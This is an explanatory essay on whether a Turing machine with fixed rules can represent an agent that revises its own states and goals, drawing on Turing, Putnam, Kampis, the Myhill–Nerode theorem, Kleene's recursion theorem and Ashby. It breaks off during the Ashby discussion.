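# Can a Turing machine represent an agent that revises its own states and goals?

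## What are Turing machines, agents and goals in this debate?

A Turing machine is an abstract computing device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. The mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to prove that no general procedure can decide which statements of first-order logic are provable. It has since become the standard model of what a computer can compute. Some writers conclude that no Turing machine can represent an agent like a person, because the table of rules never changes while the machine runs, whereas people's knowledge and goals do change.

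A violinist might learn at thirty that a nerve disease will end her playing. For a year she wants only her old life back. Then she starts to teach and finds that she cares about it. In her twenties she resented the afternoons she gave to younger students as lost practice, but now she sees them as the beginning of her real work. Her knowledge changed on the day of the diagnosis, while her goal and her view of her past changed later, although the past itself was the same.

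Whether a machine with one unchanging table of rules can represent an agent that revises its own states and goals depends on what stays fixed in a Turing machine and how strictly we define "represent".

### The control state and the configuration

The simplest machine relevant to this debate is the finite-state machine, which has no tape. It has a finite list of internal states and moves between them as inputs arrive. *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, defines one common variety, the Moore machine, by its lists of states, inputs and outputs, a starting state and two functions. One function determines the next state from the present state and input. The other assigns an output to each state. The machine can run indefinitely, turning a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. Its only memory is its current state, so a machine with eight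 states can distinguish at most eight kinds of input history, however long it runs.

A Turing machine also has a finite list of internal states, the control states, but it adds a tape with no end and a head that scans one square at a time. Its transition function takes the present control state and the scanned symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move and the next control state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has a tiny example, a machine that writes 0101… for ever. If a blank square counts as 0, two rules are enough:

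- in control state q₁, scanning 0: write 0, move right, go to q₂;
- in control state q₂, scanning 0: write 1, move right, go to q₁.

Its first few steps look like this.

| Steps taken | Control state | Written so far | Head is on square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q₁ | nothing | 1 |
| 1 | q₂ | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | q₁ | 01 | 3 |
| 3 | q₂ | 010 | 4 |
| 4 | q₁ | 0101 | 5 |

"State" can mean a machine's control state or its configuration, which consists of the control state, tape contents and head position and fixes what the machine does next. After two steps, this machine is back in control state q₁, but its configuration is different because the tape and head position have changed. It has only two control states, but it never returns to an earlier configuration, so the claim that it "has only finitely many states" is true only if "state" means control state. Its two rules stay the same throughout.

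Older texts add to the confusion. Turing called the control state an "m-configuration", used "configuration" for the control state plus the scanned symbol, and used "complete configuration" for what most people now call the configuration.

### Machines that keep receiving input

The textbook Turing machine gets one input, runs and halts. To add 3 and 4, for example, it starts with a block of four 1s and a block of five 1s on the tape (a number n takes n + 1 marks, so that zero has a mark too), turns them into a single block of eight, and halts. Each new sum starts on a fresh tape, with nothing carried over from the last one.

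That describes a violinist poorly, and a thermostat too. An interactive machine receives inputs one after another, keeps its memory between them and gives an output for each. Turing had already described "choice machines", which wait at certain points for an outside operator to choose, but he set them aside as irrelevant to his purpose. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models interaction with two Turing machines, one for the agent and one for its environment. The agent writes an action on a tape that the environment reads, then the environment writes a perception on a second tape that the agent reads, and the cycle repeats. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

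The important feature is that the machine's configuration persists from one cycle to the next. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) defines this explicitly. The machine starts processing each observation with the control state, tape contents and head position it had when it finished the previous one. The definition also requires the computation after each observation to halt, so the machine finishes every reply, but the sequence of replies has no end. The machine can also answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday with no change to its transition function, because its configuration has changed. Several published designs, including persistent Turing machines, follow this pattern.

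### Policies and utility functions

The textbook section *Agents and Environments* defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment, so people, worms, robots and corporations all count. Its running example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Each day the program checks the price and the stock. If fewer than five dozen rolls are left and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days, it orders four dozen. Otherwise, if fewer than a dozen are left, it orders a dozen. In all other cases it orders none.

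That buying rule is a policy, a function from the inputs received so far to the next action. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) let the policy depend on the agent's past actions as well as its inputs. This makes no difference for a deterministic agent, since one can work out its past actions from the policy and the inputs, as Hutter points out.

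A policy may depend on the whole history, but the agent that carries it out has only its present input and what it has stored in memory. In *Agents and Environments*, this memory can include facts, a model of the world, estimates of how good each action is, and the goals the agent has yet to achieve, which it can remove or replace as it goes along.

This use of "policy" is wider than the everyday one. Consider Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and corrects it after every result. Many people would say that the program's policy changes as it learns, using "policy" to mean its current map from situations to actions. Everitt and colleagues say that it follows a single policy throughout, because one function from histories to actions specifies what the program will do after any sequence of results.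 Both descriptions fit the program equally well, so "the agent changed its policy" can be true in one sense of "policy" and false in the other.

A utility function scores outcomes or histories and so states what an agent aims at. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, a function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the total is a sum in which later scores count for less:

U = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

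Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent discounts later scores. With γ = 0.9, a good result two steps later counts for 81% of what it would count for now. In Hutter's simpler setup, each perception includes a reward, and the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards. The score then comes from the environment, whereas the first kind of utility function can also depend on the agent's own actions.

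In these terms, the obvious way to describe the violinist is with two utility functions. The first assigned high scores to histories full of concerts. Some time after the diagnosis, it was replaced by one that assigned high scores to histories in which her students play well. This describes her from the outside and leaves open whether anything in her head corresponds to either function.

### What a machine can compute

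A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any argument, produces the right value after finitely many steps. The definition sets no limit on time or tape, so it covers functions that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Some functions are still not computable, and the best-known example is the halting problem. No Turing machine can determine, for every machine and every input, whether that machine will eventually stop.

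The definition extends fairly easily to agents. A policy is computable if a single Turing machine can compute the next action from any finite history. Hutter notes that if a computable function produces its outputs in order, without using later inputs, then an interactive machine can carry it out.

A universal Turing machine can carry out any other Turing machine's rules when they are written on its tape. Turing wrote rules as strings of letters: control state number i becomes D followed by i letters A, symbol number j becomes D followed by j letters C, and R means a move to the right. The second rule of the small machine above (in q₂, scanning 0, write 1, move right, go to q₁) becomes DAADDCRDA. Replacing the letters with digits according to his key gives the number 311332531.

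The universal machine stores the simulated machine's coded rules in one region of its tape and writes that machine's successive configurations in another. At each step of the simulation, it finds the rule that applies to the latest configuration and writes the next one. The simulation therefore uses two tables of rules. The universal machine's own transition function stays fixed, while the coded table is a string of the same sort of symbols as everything else on the tape. The claim that "the rules cannot change" could refer to either table.

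The usual answer to how much Turing machines can compute is the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could obtain by an effective method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Nobody has found a counterexample to the thesis, but nobody can strictly prove it, because the idea of an effective method is informal.

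The Church–Turing thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it is about functions and the clerks who used to calculate them by rote. Luttik and Yang (2016), in *On the Executability of Interactive Computation*, stress the difference between computing a function's value and what modern systems do, which is interact with their surroundings without being meant to terminate. *Thoughts on sub-Turing interactive computability* (2024) extends the idea to interaction through a separate thesis that generalises the original. Anyone who cites the Church–Turing thesis to show that a Turing machine can represent the violinist therefore needs another premise, for instance that her responses to whatever might happen to her form a computable policy, but denying that premise does not refute the thesis.

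### Three senses of "represent"

If she does have a computable policy, a machine could represent her in a behavioural sense, meaning that it gives the same output as she would after every possible sequence of inputs. A recording of her actual life would not be enough, because the machine must also match what she would have done if the diagnosis had come at twenty, or if it had turned out to be wrong.

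Stepwise representation also requires the machine's configurations to match the agent's internal states one by one. Two versions of the household shopper can behave identically without meeting this requirement. One stores only the last 20 days' prices, while the other stores every price it has ever seen and averages the last 20. They always place the same orders. But if two pasts differ only in what toilet paper cost three years ago, the first version ends up in the same internal state after both, while the second ends up in two different states. The two versions' states therefore can't be matched one by one.

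Computer scientists have many standards for judging whether two systems behave the same way. Luttik and Yang use one called branching bisimilarity. Two systems meet it if their states, including their starting states, can be paired so that whenever one state in a pair allows a visible step, the other allows the same step and leads to a partner of the new state. The standard ignores purely internal steps along the way. It also lets several states of one system share a partner in the other, unlike a one-to-one match.

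Explanatory representation also requires the model to identify the agent's goals and reasons as goals and reasons. A complete list of configurations need not do this, since nothing in the list marks one string of symbols as a goal and another as a reminder.

Some researchers have tried to make this demand exact. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) starts from a POMDP, a kind of decision problem in which the agent sees only part of its situation, and a Moore machine with an element of chance. The machine counts as a rational agent with beliefs and goals if it meets two conditions. An observer must be able to assign a belief to each of its states so that the beliefs change with new input as probability theory requires, and the machine's outputs must be the best ones for the goal given those beliefs. The beliefs have to be consistent, but they can be false.

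It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. Everitt and colleagues observe that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to the actions the policy prescribes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist studying a robot whose purpose she does not know, and allows that several different goals may fit what the robot does. According to *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), a system generally has many interpretations, and the observer chooses among them.

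Whether a machine represents the violinist can therefore depend on which sense of "represent" is meant. If a machine stores all its inputs and works out each reply afresh, and its replies match hers in every possible life, it represents her behaviourally. But it doesn't represent her stepwise if two different childhoods could have left her in exactly the same frame of mind, because its tape would still record which one she had. Two observers who agreed on all of this could still disagree about her goals. One might say that she gave up music for teaching, while the other might say that she had always wanted to be needed and that the violin was only her first way of achieving that.

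## Why might a fixed machine seem unable to change its own goals?

The argument against the machine has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules of a Turing machine never change while it runs.
2. An agent's goals are among the rules that govern it.
3. The goals of some agents, people among them, change.
4. So those agents are not Turing machines.

The argument has no standard source. Some writers state it in terms of rules, others in terms of internal states or programs that rewrite themselves. One of the clearest statements comes from Turing, who raised the argument in order to answer it.

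A Turing machine's rules are fixed, so a machine with two rules never acquires a third. An agent's goals seem at first to work like those rules. If a violinist wants a concert career, that goal determines how she spends her mornings, much as a table of rules determines what a machine writes next. But the violinist can come to want something else, for example after a diagnosis. If goals are like rules, a machine that can't change its rules seems unable to change its goals.

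The conclusion is about what an agent is, though, and a machine can represent something without being it, as a forecasting program represents the weather. Even if the violinist is not a Turing machine, some Turing machine might represent her behaviourally. To rule that out, the argument needs a further assumption, presumably that anything with fixed rules must keep behaving in the same way. An interactive machine that answers the same question differently on Monday and on Friday is a counterexample to that assumption. One might still suspect that such a machine only appears to have changed, since its table determined from the start what it would do on Friday.

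### Turing's paradox of the learning machine

Turing twice discussed the suspicion that a fixed machine cannot change itself. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory first published in 1968, he remarked that people sometimes speak of a machine as modifying itself. He thought this was a convenient way to talk but, strictly speaking, nonsense. By a "machine" he meant the whole relation between each configuration and the next, and that relation cannot change over time, just as squaring a number cannot turn into cubing it.

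Someone who starts watching a machine after a certain event sees only its later configurations. A short description of those may be very different from a short description of what the machine did before. It is therefore natural and convenient, though loose, for the observer to say that the machine has changed, even though one longer description covers both periods.

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a machine with a simple, child-like program and then educating it. He expected some readers to find this paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, which seems to leave no way for learning to change them. He agreed that these rules are "quite time-invariant", but replied that learning changes other, less pretentious rules with "only an ephemeral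 validity".

He added, without explaining it, that the reader might draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. One natural reading is that the Constitution lays down how Congress makes laws and stays fixed while the laws change. But the Constitution can change too, by a procedure it contains. The Eighteenth Amendment prohibited the liquor trade in 1919, and the Twenty-first repealed it in 1933.

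Turing's design for a child machine makes the reply more concrete. In one version, the machine has a built-in system of logical inference, and its store is full of propositions with different statuses, such as established facts, conjectures and statements by an authority. Some propositions are imperatives, and the builder sets up the machine to carry out an imperative as soon as it classes that imperative as well established.

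Suppose the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine records as a fact that the teacher said so. Its store already includes the proposition that everything the teacher says is true. From these, it derives the imperative to do its homework, classes it as well established, and starts the homework. The machine is built to act on well-established imperatives, and this part of it stays fixed. But the homework imperative was added to the store and could later be lost, since Turing held that learned processes are never completely certain to give their result. If they were, he argued, they could not be unlearned.

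Turing allowed for imperatives about how to reason, such as not to use a slow method when another has proved quicker. The machine might produce some of these itself by generalising from experience. It would then be following rules that nobody had given it, even though its transition function had not changed.

### Two meanings of "rule"

Turing's reply shows that the numbered argument fails because it uses "rules" in two senses. Premise 1, that the rules never change, is true if "rules" means the transition function. Premise 2, that goals are among an agent's rules, is plausible if "rules" means the standing instructions that currently guide the agent. The conclusion follows only if "rules" means the same thing in both premises.

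If the term means the transition function throughout the argument, premise 2 claims that an agent's goals are part of the unchanging transition table. Nothing in the violinist's life supports that claim. She knows that she wanted to play concerts, but not which facts about her nervous system have stayed constant since birth, or whether that wish was ever one of them. Anyone who thinks a machine could keep its goals in memory, as data, will deny the premise, so the argument assumes what is in dispute.

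If "rules" instead means standing instructions throughout, Premise 1 is false, as the universal machine shows. The coded rule DAADDCRDA on its tape makes the simulated machine write 1, move right and go to control state q₁. If another part of the program adds an A to the end of that rule, the simulated machine goes to q₂ instead and writes 0111… where it would have written 0101…. An instruction that governed the output has changed, but the universal machine's own table has not.

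Turing had found the same fault in a related argument, which holds that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. A driver may have a rule for red lights and a rule for green ones, but no rule for when both come on together. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality, but he distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can be conscious of and act on, from "laws of behaviour", which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch a man he will squeak".

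If the argument is about rules of conduct, its premise is credible but its conclusion does not follow, because a machine need not have such rules. If it is about laws of behaviour, the conclusion follows, because every machine is subject to such laws, but nobody can establish the premise. Only scientific observation can reveal laws of behaviour, and no amount of searching could show that there are none.

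Turing illustrated this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, and when someone gave it a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. If an observer can fail to find the fixed rules of a program that small, then the failure of the violinist's friends to foresee her change of heart is no evidence that it broke a fixed law.

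### Putnam's argument from learning and memory

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a version of the argument that concerns states and does not depend on the word "rule". In the 1960s he had defended functionalism, the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is the part it plays among a person's inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever the brain is made of. His paper *The Nature of Mental States* proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and modelled the organism as a probabilistic automaton, which is like a Turing machine except that chance enters into its transitions. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* describes the simplest Turing-machine version of functionalism, in which mental states are "total" states of a Turing machine.

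Putnam once held that a whole human being is a Turing machine, and that each psychological state is either one of the machine's states or a set of alternative machine states. He gave up this view in *Philosophy and our mental life*, an essay from the 1970s (Cambridge University Press, online 2010). Murphy (2025), in *Functionalism vs Materialism*, quotes him calling the earlier view "essentially wrong".

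One of Putnam's reasons was that a machine is in only one such state at a time, whereas a person can have a headache, hear a siren and be about to speak all at once. The more relevant reason here is that whether a state counts as jealousy depends on what the person has learned. To be jealous of a conductor's regard for a rival, a person must have learned who the two of them are and a good deal about how people treat one another. What a machine reads may send it into q₂, but q₂ is the same state however the machine got there, because only its place in the rule table defines it. Putnam concluded that jealousy is neither a machine state nor a set of alternative machine states.

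For this to work, "state" must mean control state, and whatever the machine learns must be on the tape. In *The External Tape Hypothesis*, a doctoral thesis on Turing machines as models of the mind, Wells finds Putnam careless about this distinction in his papers of the 1960s. In one, Putnam wrote that a table of rules completely describes a Turing machine. Wells objects that the table describes only the control, and that a full description must include what is on the tape. Anyone who equates the machine with its table will naturally conclude that a machine with a fixed table cannot change.

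The boundary has also moved since Turing drew it. According to Dresner's *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, Turing's 1936 paper placed memory in the control states, and calling the tape the machine's memory became usual only later. In 1936 the tape stood for the sheet of paper in front of a human calculator, and changes of control state stood for what the calculator kept in mind. The machine that writes 0101… uses this kind of memory. It never rereads the squares it has filled, so it writes a 1 after a 0 only because it is in q₂. A control state can therefore carry a little memory, but the rule table is finite and can't have a separate entry for every rival someone might come to resent.

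Putnam's argument no longer applies if "state" means configuration, because a configuration includes everything stored on the tape. Jealousy would correspond to a huge class of configurations, since jealous people have learned different things about different rivals. A list of configurations would not pick out that class, and we would need a psychological theory to say what its members have in common. So Putnam has a good case against reading a person's goals off a rule table, and he shows how much an explanatory representation has to add. But he gives no reason to doubt that a machine could match the violinist's behaviour, or even that its configurations could match her inner states one by one.

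Wells reports that by 1988 Putnam had gone further, holding that nobody can tell one concept or belief from another without reference to the environment. If that is right, even a machine's complete configuration would not settle whom it was jealous of. A complete description of the violinist's brain would not settle whom she was jealous of either, so the problem is not specific to machines.

### How far down can a program rewrite itself?

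Turing's learning machine keeps one layer of rules fixed. In *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* (1995), the theoretical biologist George Kampis examined whether a cleverer machine could do without that layer. He starts from LISP, a programming language in which a program can alter its own text while it runs. An interpreter underneath the program translates its instructions into the processor's machine code. The interpreter stays the same however much the program changes its text, and it has to, because otherwise nothing would carry out the new text.

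A programmer could go further and devise a language that changes its own interpreter, and then the operating system. These changes stop at the processor chip, which carries out machine-code instructions the way its makers built it to. A program in charge of a chip factory could order itself a different processor, but both processors would work by the same physical laws.

Kampis concludes that partial self-modification is easy but that no algorithm can modify itself completely, because a completely self-modifying system would have no definition. If a system's present rules determine its next rules, something must also determine how the present rules apply. If that stays constant, the system has a fixed part. If it changes, something else must determine how it changes, and so on without end. With nothing held constant, there is no fact about what the system does next.

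He compares this with learning English from only an English dictionary. Someone who knows no human language can look up every word but will find only more English words. To get started, she needs something from outside the dictionary, such as a person who points at a chair. For programs, the processor fills that role.

Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber presented in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), seems at first to be a counterexample. Each move is a proposal to change a rule. The players vote on it, and the current rules determine how many votes it needs. Kampis counts 29 initial rules, some harder to change than others, much as a constitution is harder to change than a statute. But the players can change any of them. They could even turn the game into Monopoly by adding rules for a board, dice and cards and repealing all the others, including the rules about changing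 rules.

Every written rule in Nomic can be removed and the game still continues. The players remain, and they read the rules, count the votes and act on the result. Kampis points out that in Nomic as it stands, the changes come from outside the rule set. He asks whether a set of rules could prescribe all its own transformations, even those that happen after the original rules are gone.

A fixed machine could change its own rules in a limited sense. Suppose the players of a game write its rules in a formal language, and a program casts all the votes on rule changes, applies the rules in force and stores the new ones. After enough rounds, none of the original rules might remain. The program would still be an ordinary Turing machine with a fixed table, and Kampis would call this partial self-modification because the part that applies the rules never changes.

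One of his puzzles shows what that fixed part is for. In his version, Nomic has two voting chambers. Chamber A passes a law requiring chamber B to decide by 6 votes to 3 from now on, instead of 5 to 4. The law needs B's approval, and B rejects it by 5 to 4. The rejection stands under the old majority but fails under the new one. Human players can argue about which majority applies. A deterministic program always goes on to exactly one next configuration, so its fixed table has to determine whether the rejection stands, even if no written rule of the game does.

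### Must an agent be able to change everything about itself?

Defenders of the original argument could fall back on Kampis's result. They could grant that a machine can change its stored instructions, but argue that real agents can change themselves at a deeper level, whereas a machine always has a bottom layer that it cannot change.

The violinist also has a fixed bottom layer: the laws of physics and chemistry that govern her brain cells. When she learned to care about teaching, the connections between those cells presumably changed, and perhaps so did some of the processes that control how such connections form, but the laws stayed the same. If changing a goal requires complete self-modification, then she has never changed a goal, and premise 3 is false of people as well as machines. If partial self-modification is enough, a machine with a fixed transition function can change its goals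 too.

Kampis would not accept this choice as it stands. He traces the limit on programs to the separation of software from hardware, and he argues that living systems, which manufacture their own components, have no such separation. If he is right, nobody could write down in advance a set of rules that covers their changes. That could be true even if the laws of chemistry are constant. The original argument was that anything that runs on unchanging rules cannot change its goals, and the violinist is a counterexample if constant physical laws govern her body.

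For the same reason, she is not an example of a Turing machine. Turing thought that anything subject to complete laws of behaviour is some sort of machine, but not necessarily one that moves between states in separate steps, and he said that the nervous system does not work in such steps. Dresner also stresses that the Church–Turing thesis does not imply that a Turing machine can compute every physical process.

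Turing answered that a digital computer could still give the right sort of reply. He imagined someone asking a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others lower probabilities. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Being hard to tell apart is a weaker condition than behavioural representation, which would still require the violinist's responses to form a computable policy. The change in her goals is not evidence about whether they do.

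## How can fixed rules produce changing goals?

A robot on a track takes one step at every tick of a clock, towards place A at one end or place B at the other. At each tick it also receives one of two inputs, a signal or silence. It starts by heading for A. The first signal makes it head for B. The second makes it head for A again, and after that it ignores every signal.

The robot needs three states. With two possible inputs in each state, its transition function has six entries.

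| State | Heads for | Next state after silence | Next state after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 3 |

If the inputs are silence, signal, silence, signal, signal, the robot passes through states 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. It heads for A in state 1, B in state 2 and A in state 3, so its goal changes twice. Its rule for changing goals changes once, when it enters state 3, because a signal does nothing there but reverses its direction in states 1 and 2. The six entries stay the same throughout.

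States 1 and 3 both send the robot towards A, so someone watching it between signals would see no difference. Its response to the next signal would show which state it was in. Two states would not be enough, because a single A state would have to switch the goal to B at the first signal but keep it at A at the third. The robot's state must therefore determine both its present goal and how it would respond to anything that could happen next.

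It is generous to call a direction of travel a goal, but a similar construction works for agents of any complexity.

### Every policy has a fixed machine

Take any policy π. The following machine carries it out:

- its states are all the finite sequences of inputs;
- it starts in the empty sequence;
- in state h, on input x, it moves to hx, the same sequence with x added at the end;
- in state h, it performs the action π(h).

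The machine starts with an empty record and appends each input to it, so after the inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ its state is x₁x₂…xₙ. It then takes the action π(x₁x₂…xₙ), as the policy prescribes.

Every policy therefore has a behavioural representation with a fixed transition function, even if the agent changes its goals many times or changes how it revises them. All agents that can receive the same inputs share the same transition function, because it only adds each new input to a record of past inputs. In this representation, those agents differ only in their output functions.

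This makes the theorem easy to prove but not very informative. The output function is just the agent's policy under another name, so building an agent's diary machine doesn't explain how the agent works.

The theorem requires that the agent's action depend only on inputs it has already received, so a robot that heads today for wherever tomorrow's signal will point has no policy in this sense. We must also be able to specify in advance what counts as an input. If the agent tosses coins, we can treat the results as further inputs or let the output function give probabilities instead of actions.

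### When finitely many states are enough

The diary machine has infinitely many states, nearly all of them unnecessary for the three-state robot. Whether the first signal came at tick 3 or tick 300 makes no difference to the robot's later actions. Two histories are equivalent if the policy prescribes the same action after both, and continues to do so whenever the same inputs follow both. The robot has infinitely many possible histories but only three classes of equivalent ones: those with no signals, those with one, and those with two or more.

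A finite-state machine can carry out a policy exactly when the policy's histories fall into finitely many such classes. This is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about which sets of strings a finite-state machine can recognise.

If there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a machine in which input x leads from the class of h to the class of hx. This transition doesn't depend on which member of the class we pick, because if h and h′ lead to the same behaviour under every continuation, so do hx and h′x. Conversely, if a machine with n states carries out the policy, any two histories that leave it in the same state lead to the same behaviour under every continuation, so there are at most n classes. The number of classes is therefore the smallest number of states that can carry out the policy.

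After a small change, no machine with a finite number of states can control the robot correctly. The robot now receives two kinds of signal, one for A and one for B, and must head for whichever place has had more signals so far, or for A if they are level. Suppose a machine with 50 states could do this. B's lead can be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50, which gives 51 histories, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, say those with leads of 12 and 37. If 12 signals for A then arrive, the robot should head for A in the first case, where the count is now level, and for B in the second, where B still leads by 25. The machine does the same thing in both cases, so it gets one wrong. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

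A finite machine is enough if the number of signals is limited. For up to 100 signals, 201 states are enough, one for each possible lead from 100 for A to 100 for B. For up to 1,000 signals, 2,001 states are enough. But no single finite machine works for an unlimited number of signals.

Any agent that lives for a limited time and can distinguish only finitely many inputs has finitely many possible histories, so some finite table matches its behaviour exactly. If a violinist's experience comes down to finitely many distinguishable inputs at each of finitely many moments, such a table exists for her, however often she changes her mind. Nobody could write it out, since even a robot with two possible inputs and a life of 100 ticks has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible histories. A Turing machine is useful for describing such agents because a short program can often replace an enormous table.

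Finite machines can still adapt. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 100,000 random Moore machines of each size from two to eight states and ran them in 500 random environments. They measured how far each machine fell short of the best score in each environment and looked for the machine with the smallest worst shortfall. That shortfall was lower for larger machines, but each extra state eventually helped less. They call these results preliminary.

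In this setup, the agent and environment advance in the same time steps, so a machine that takes longer to choose an action acts later. This makes it possible to distinguish adaptation, which means finding better actions for the same situation, from self-improvement, which means finding the same action faster through internal self-modification. A machine can do both without any change to its transition function.

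### When a Turing machine is enough

An interactive Turing machine can carry out a policy exactly when the policy is computable. As Hutter noted, it can carry out any computable policy, for instance by running the policy's program on a record of all its inputs. Conversely, if an interactive machine carries out a policy and finishes every reply, the policy is computable. Another Turing machine can compute the right action for any finite history by simulating the interactive machine from the start, feeding it the inputs in order and reading off its last action.

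The vote-counting robot is well inside this boundary, since it only needs to keep a tally on its tape. Another variant, which is outside the boundary, is defined using a list of all programs in a fixed order, each started on a blank tape. At tick t, the robot heads for B if the t-th program would eventually halt, and for A if it would run forever. This robot ignores the content of its inputs but still has a policy, because the length of its history gives t.

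The diary machine can carry out this policy with the same transition function as before, but no Turing machine can. If one could, we could find out whether the 5,000th program halts by running the robot's machine for 5,000 ticks and seeing which way the robot headed. The same method would work for every program, so it would solve the halting problem.

This robot changes direction infinitely often, but so can the vote-counting robot, whose policy is computable. The two robots differ in what determines each change. No one could discover this difference by watching them, because a finite table can list the correct direction for every tick observed so far. Any finite record of an agent's behavior is therefore consistent with a computable policy.

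### Machines that edit their own tables

The three-state robot never changes its table, but an engineer might prefer to build one that does. This version has only two states, each named after the place it sends the robot.

| State | After silence | After a signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay in A | go to B |
| B | stay in B | go to A, and change the entry for a signal in A to "stay in A" |

The first signal sends this robot to B. The second sends it back and changes one entry in its rules, so later signals have no effect. It behaves just like the first robot, although it has two states instead of three and changes its own rules.

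We can turn this robot into a machine with fixed rules by counting its table as part of its state. Call the original table T and the edited one T′. The robot starts in A with table T. After one signal it is in B with table T, and after two it is in A with table T′, where it stays. These three combinations are states 1, 2 and 3 of the first robot, so saying that the robot rewrote itself describes the same event as saying that it moved from state 2 to state 3.

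The method is general. Let the larger machine's state be a pair (T, q), where T is the current table and q the current state. On input x, it looks up the entry for q and x in T, makes whatever edits the entry prescribes, and moves to the new pair:

F(T, q, x) = (T′, q′)

The function F describes how to read a table and carry out its entries, so it stays the same whatever the table contains. If the table can grow without limit, there may be infinitely many pairs, and the machine needs a tape to hold them. A universal machine's tape is a natural place for the table. This arrangement fits Turing's 1950 reply that learning changes rules that hold only temporarily.

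If the agent can also change its procedure for making edits, that procedure goes on the tape as well. The part that looks up instructions and carries them out still has to stay fixed, as Kampis argued, and each edit must be computable from the tape's contents and the machine's inputs. Edits sent in by a human programmer count as inputs.

If the interpreter carries the table along the tape beside the simulated machine's head, the time each simulated step takes depends on the table's length, not on how long the run has lasted. Simulating t steps then takes the interpreter at most c × t steps, where c depends on the table. An agent that keeps adding rules to such a table will slow down as the table grows.

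Recording every input and working out each reply afresh takes far more computation. Over 1,000 ticks, a machine that rereads its whole record each time reads 500,500 entries, whereas the three-state robot makes 1,000 table look-ups. This difference does not affect behavioural representation if the environment waits for each answer. If the clock keeps ticking while the machine works, the slower machine may act too late and so behave differently.

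### Can a program have a complete description of itself?

A universal machine can read the table on its tape, but that table does not describe the interpreter that reads it. To reason about everything that governs it, an agent would also need a description of the interpreter. It may seem impossible for a program to contain its own full description, because it would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

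Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, removes this worry. Let f be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and an input. The theorem states that there is a program e that gives the same result on every input x as f does when it receives e's own text along with x:

e(x) = f(e, x)

The program can construct its own text instead of storing it whole. For any program p that takes two inputs, let s(p) be the program that takes one input and runs p with p's own text as the first input. A mechanical procedure can produce s(p) from p by adding a line that supplies this text. Now let p be the program that, given y and x, computes s(y) and then f(s(y), x), and let e be s(p). Running e on x means running p on p and x, which gives f(s(p), x). Since s(p) is e, the result is f(e, x).

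A programmer can therefore include the step "get a copy of my own text" in any program. A robot's program could copy its own text without anyone supplying it, change the line that sets its destination, and run the new version from then on. The new version could do the same. A Turing machine can already carry out every policy that this kind of self-revision produces.

An agent that knows every line of its program may still be unable to find out what it will do next by running a copy of itself first. Suppose f runs a given program on x, waits for the answer and then gives the opposite one. The theorem supplies a program e that does this to itself. But e never answers, because if it answered A it would have to answer B, and vice versa. Instead, it starts a simulation of itself, which starts another, and so on without end.

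### Ashby's larger machine

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), apparently argued both sides of this question. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he set out to show that a machine can be determinate and still undergo spontaneous changes in its internal organisation. He was thinking of the nervous system. He wrote that there was much evidence that it was a strictly determinate physical system and also that it reorganised itself, but that some people held it could not be both. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) credits him with coining the term "self-organizing system" to make this point.

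Fifteen years later, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that a machine cannot change its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that takes a system's present states into its future ones. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sets out the argument in three steps, which can be written in symbols as follows.

Suppose first that the rule depends on the system's state, so that in state s the system follows a rule fₛ and its next state is fₛ(s). We can then define a single rule F by F(s) = fₛ(s) for every s. F never changes, and it was the system's organisation all along, so we were wrong to describe that organisation as changing.

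Next, suppose the rule depends on an external input, so that input a makes the system follow rule fₐ. The organisation now changes when the input changes, but the system has not changed it by itself.

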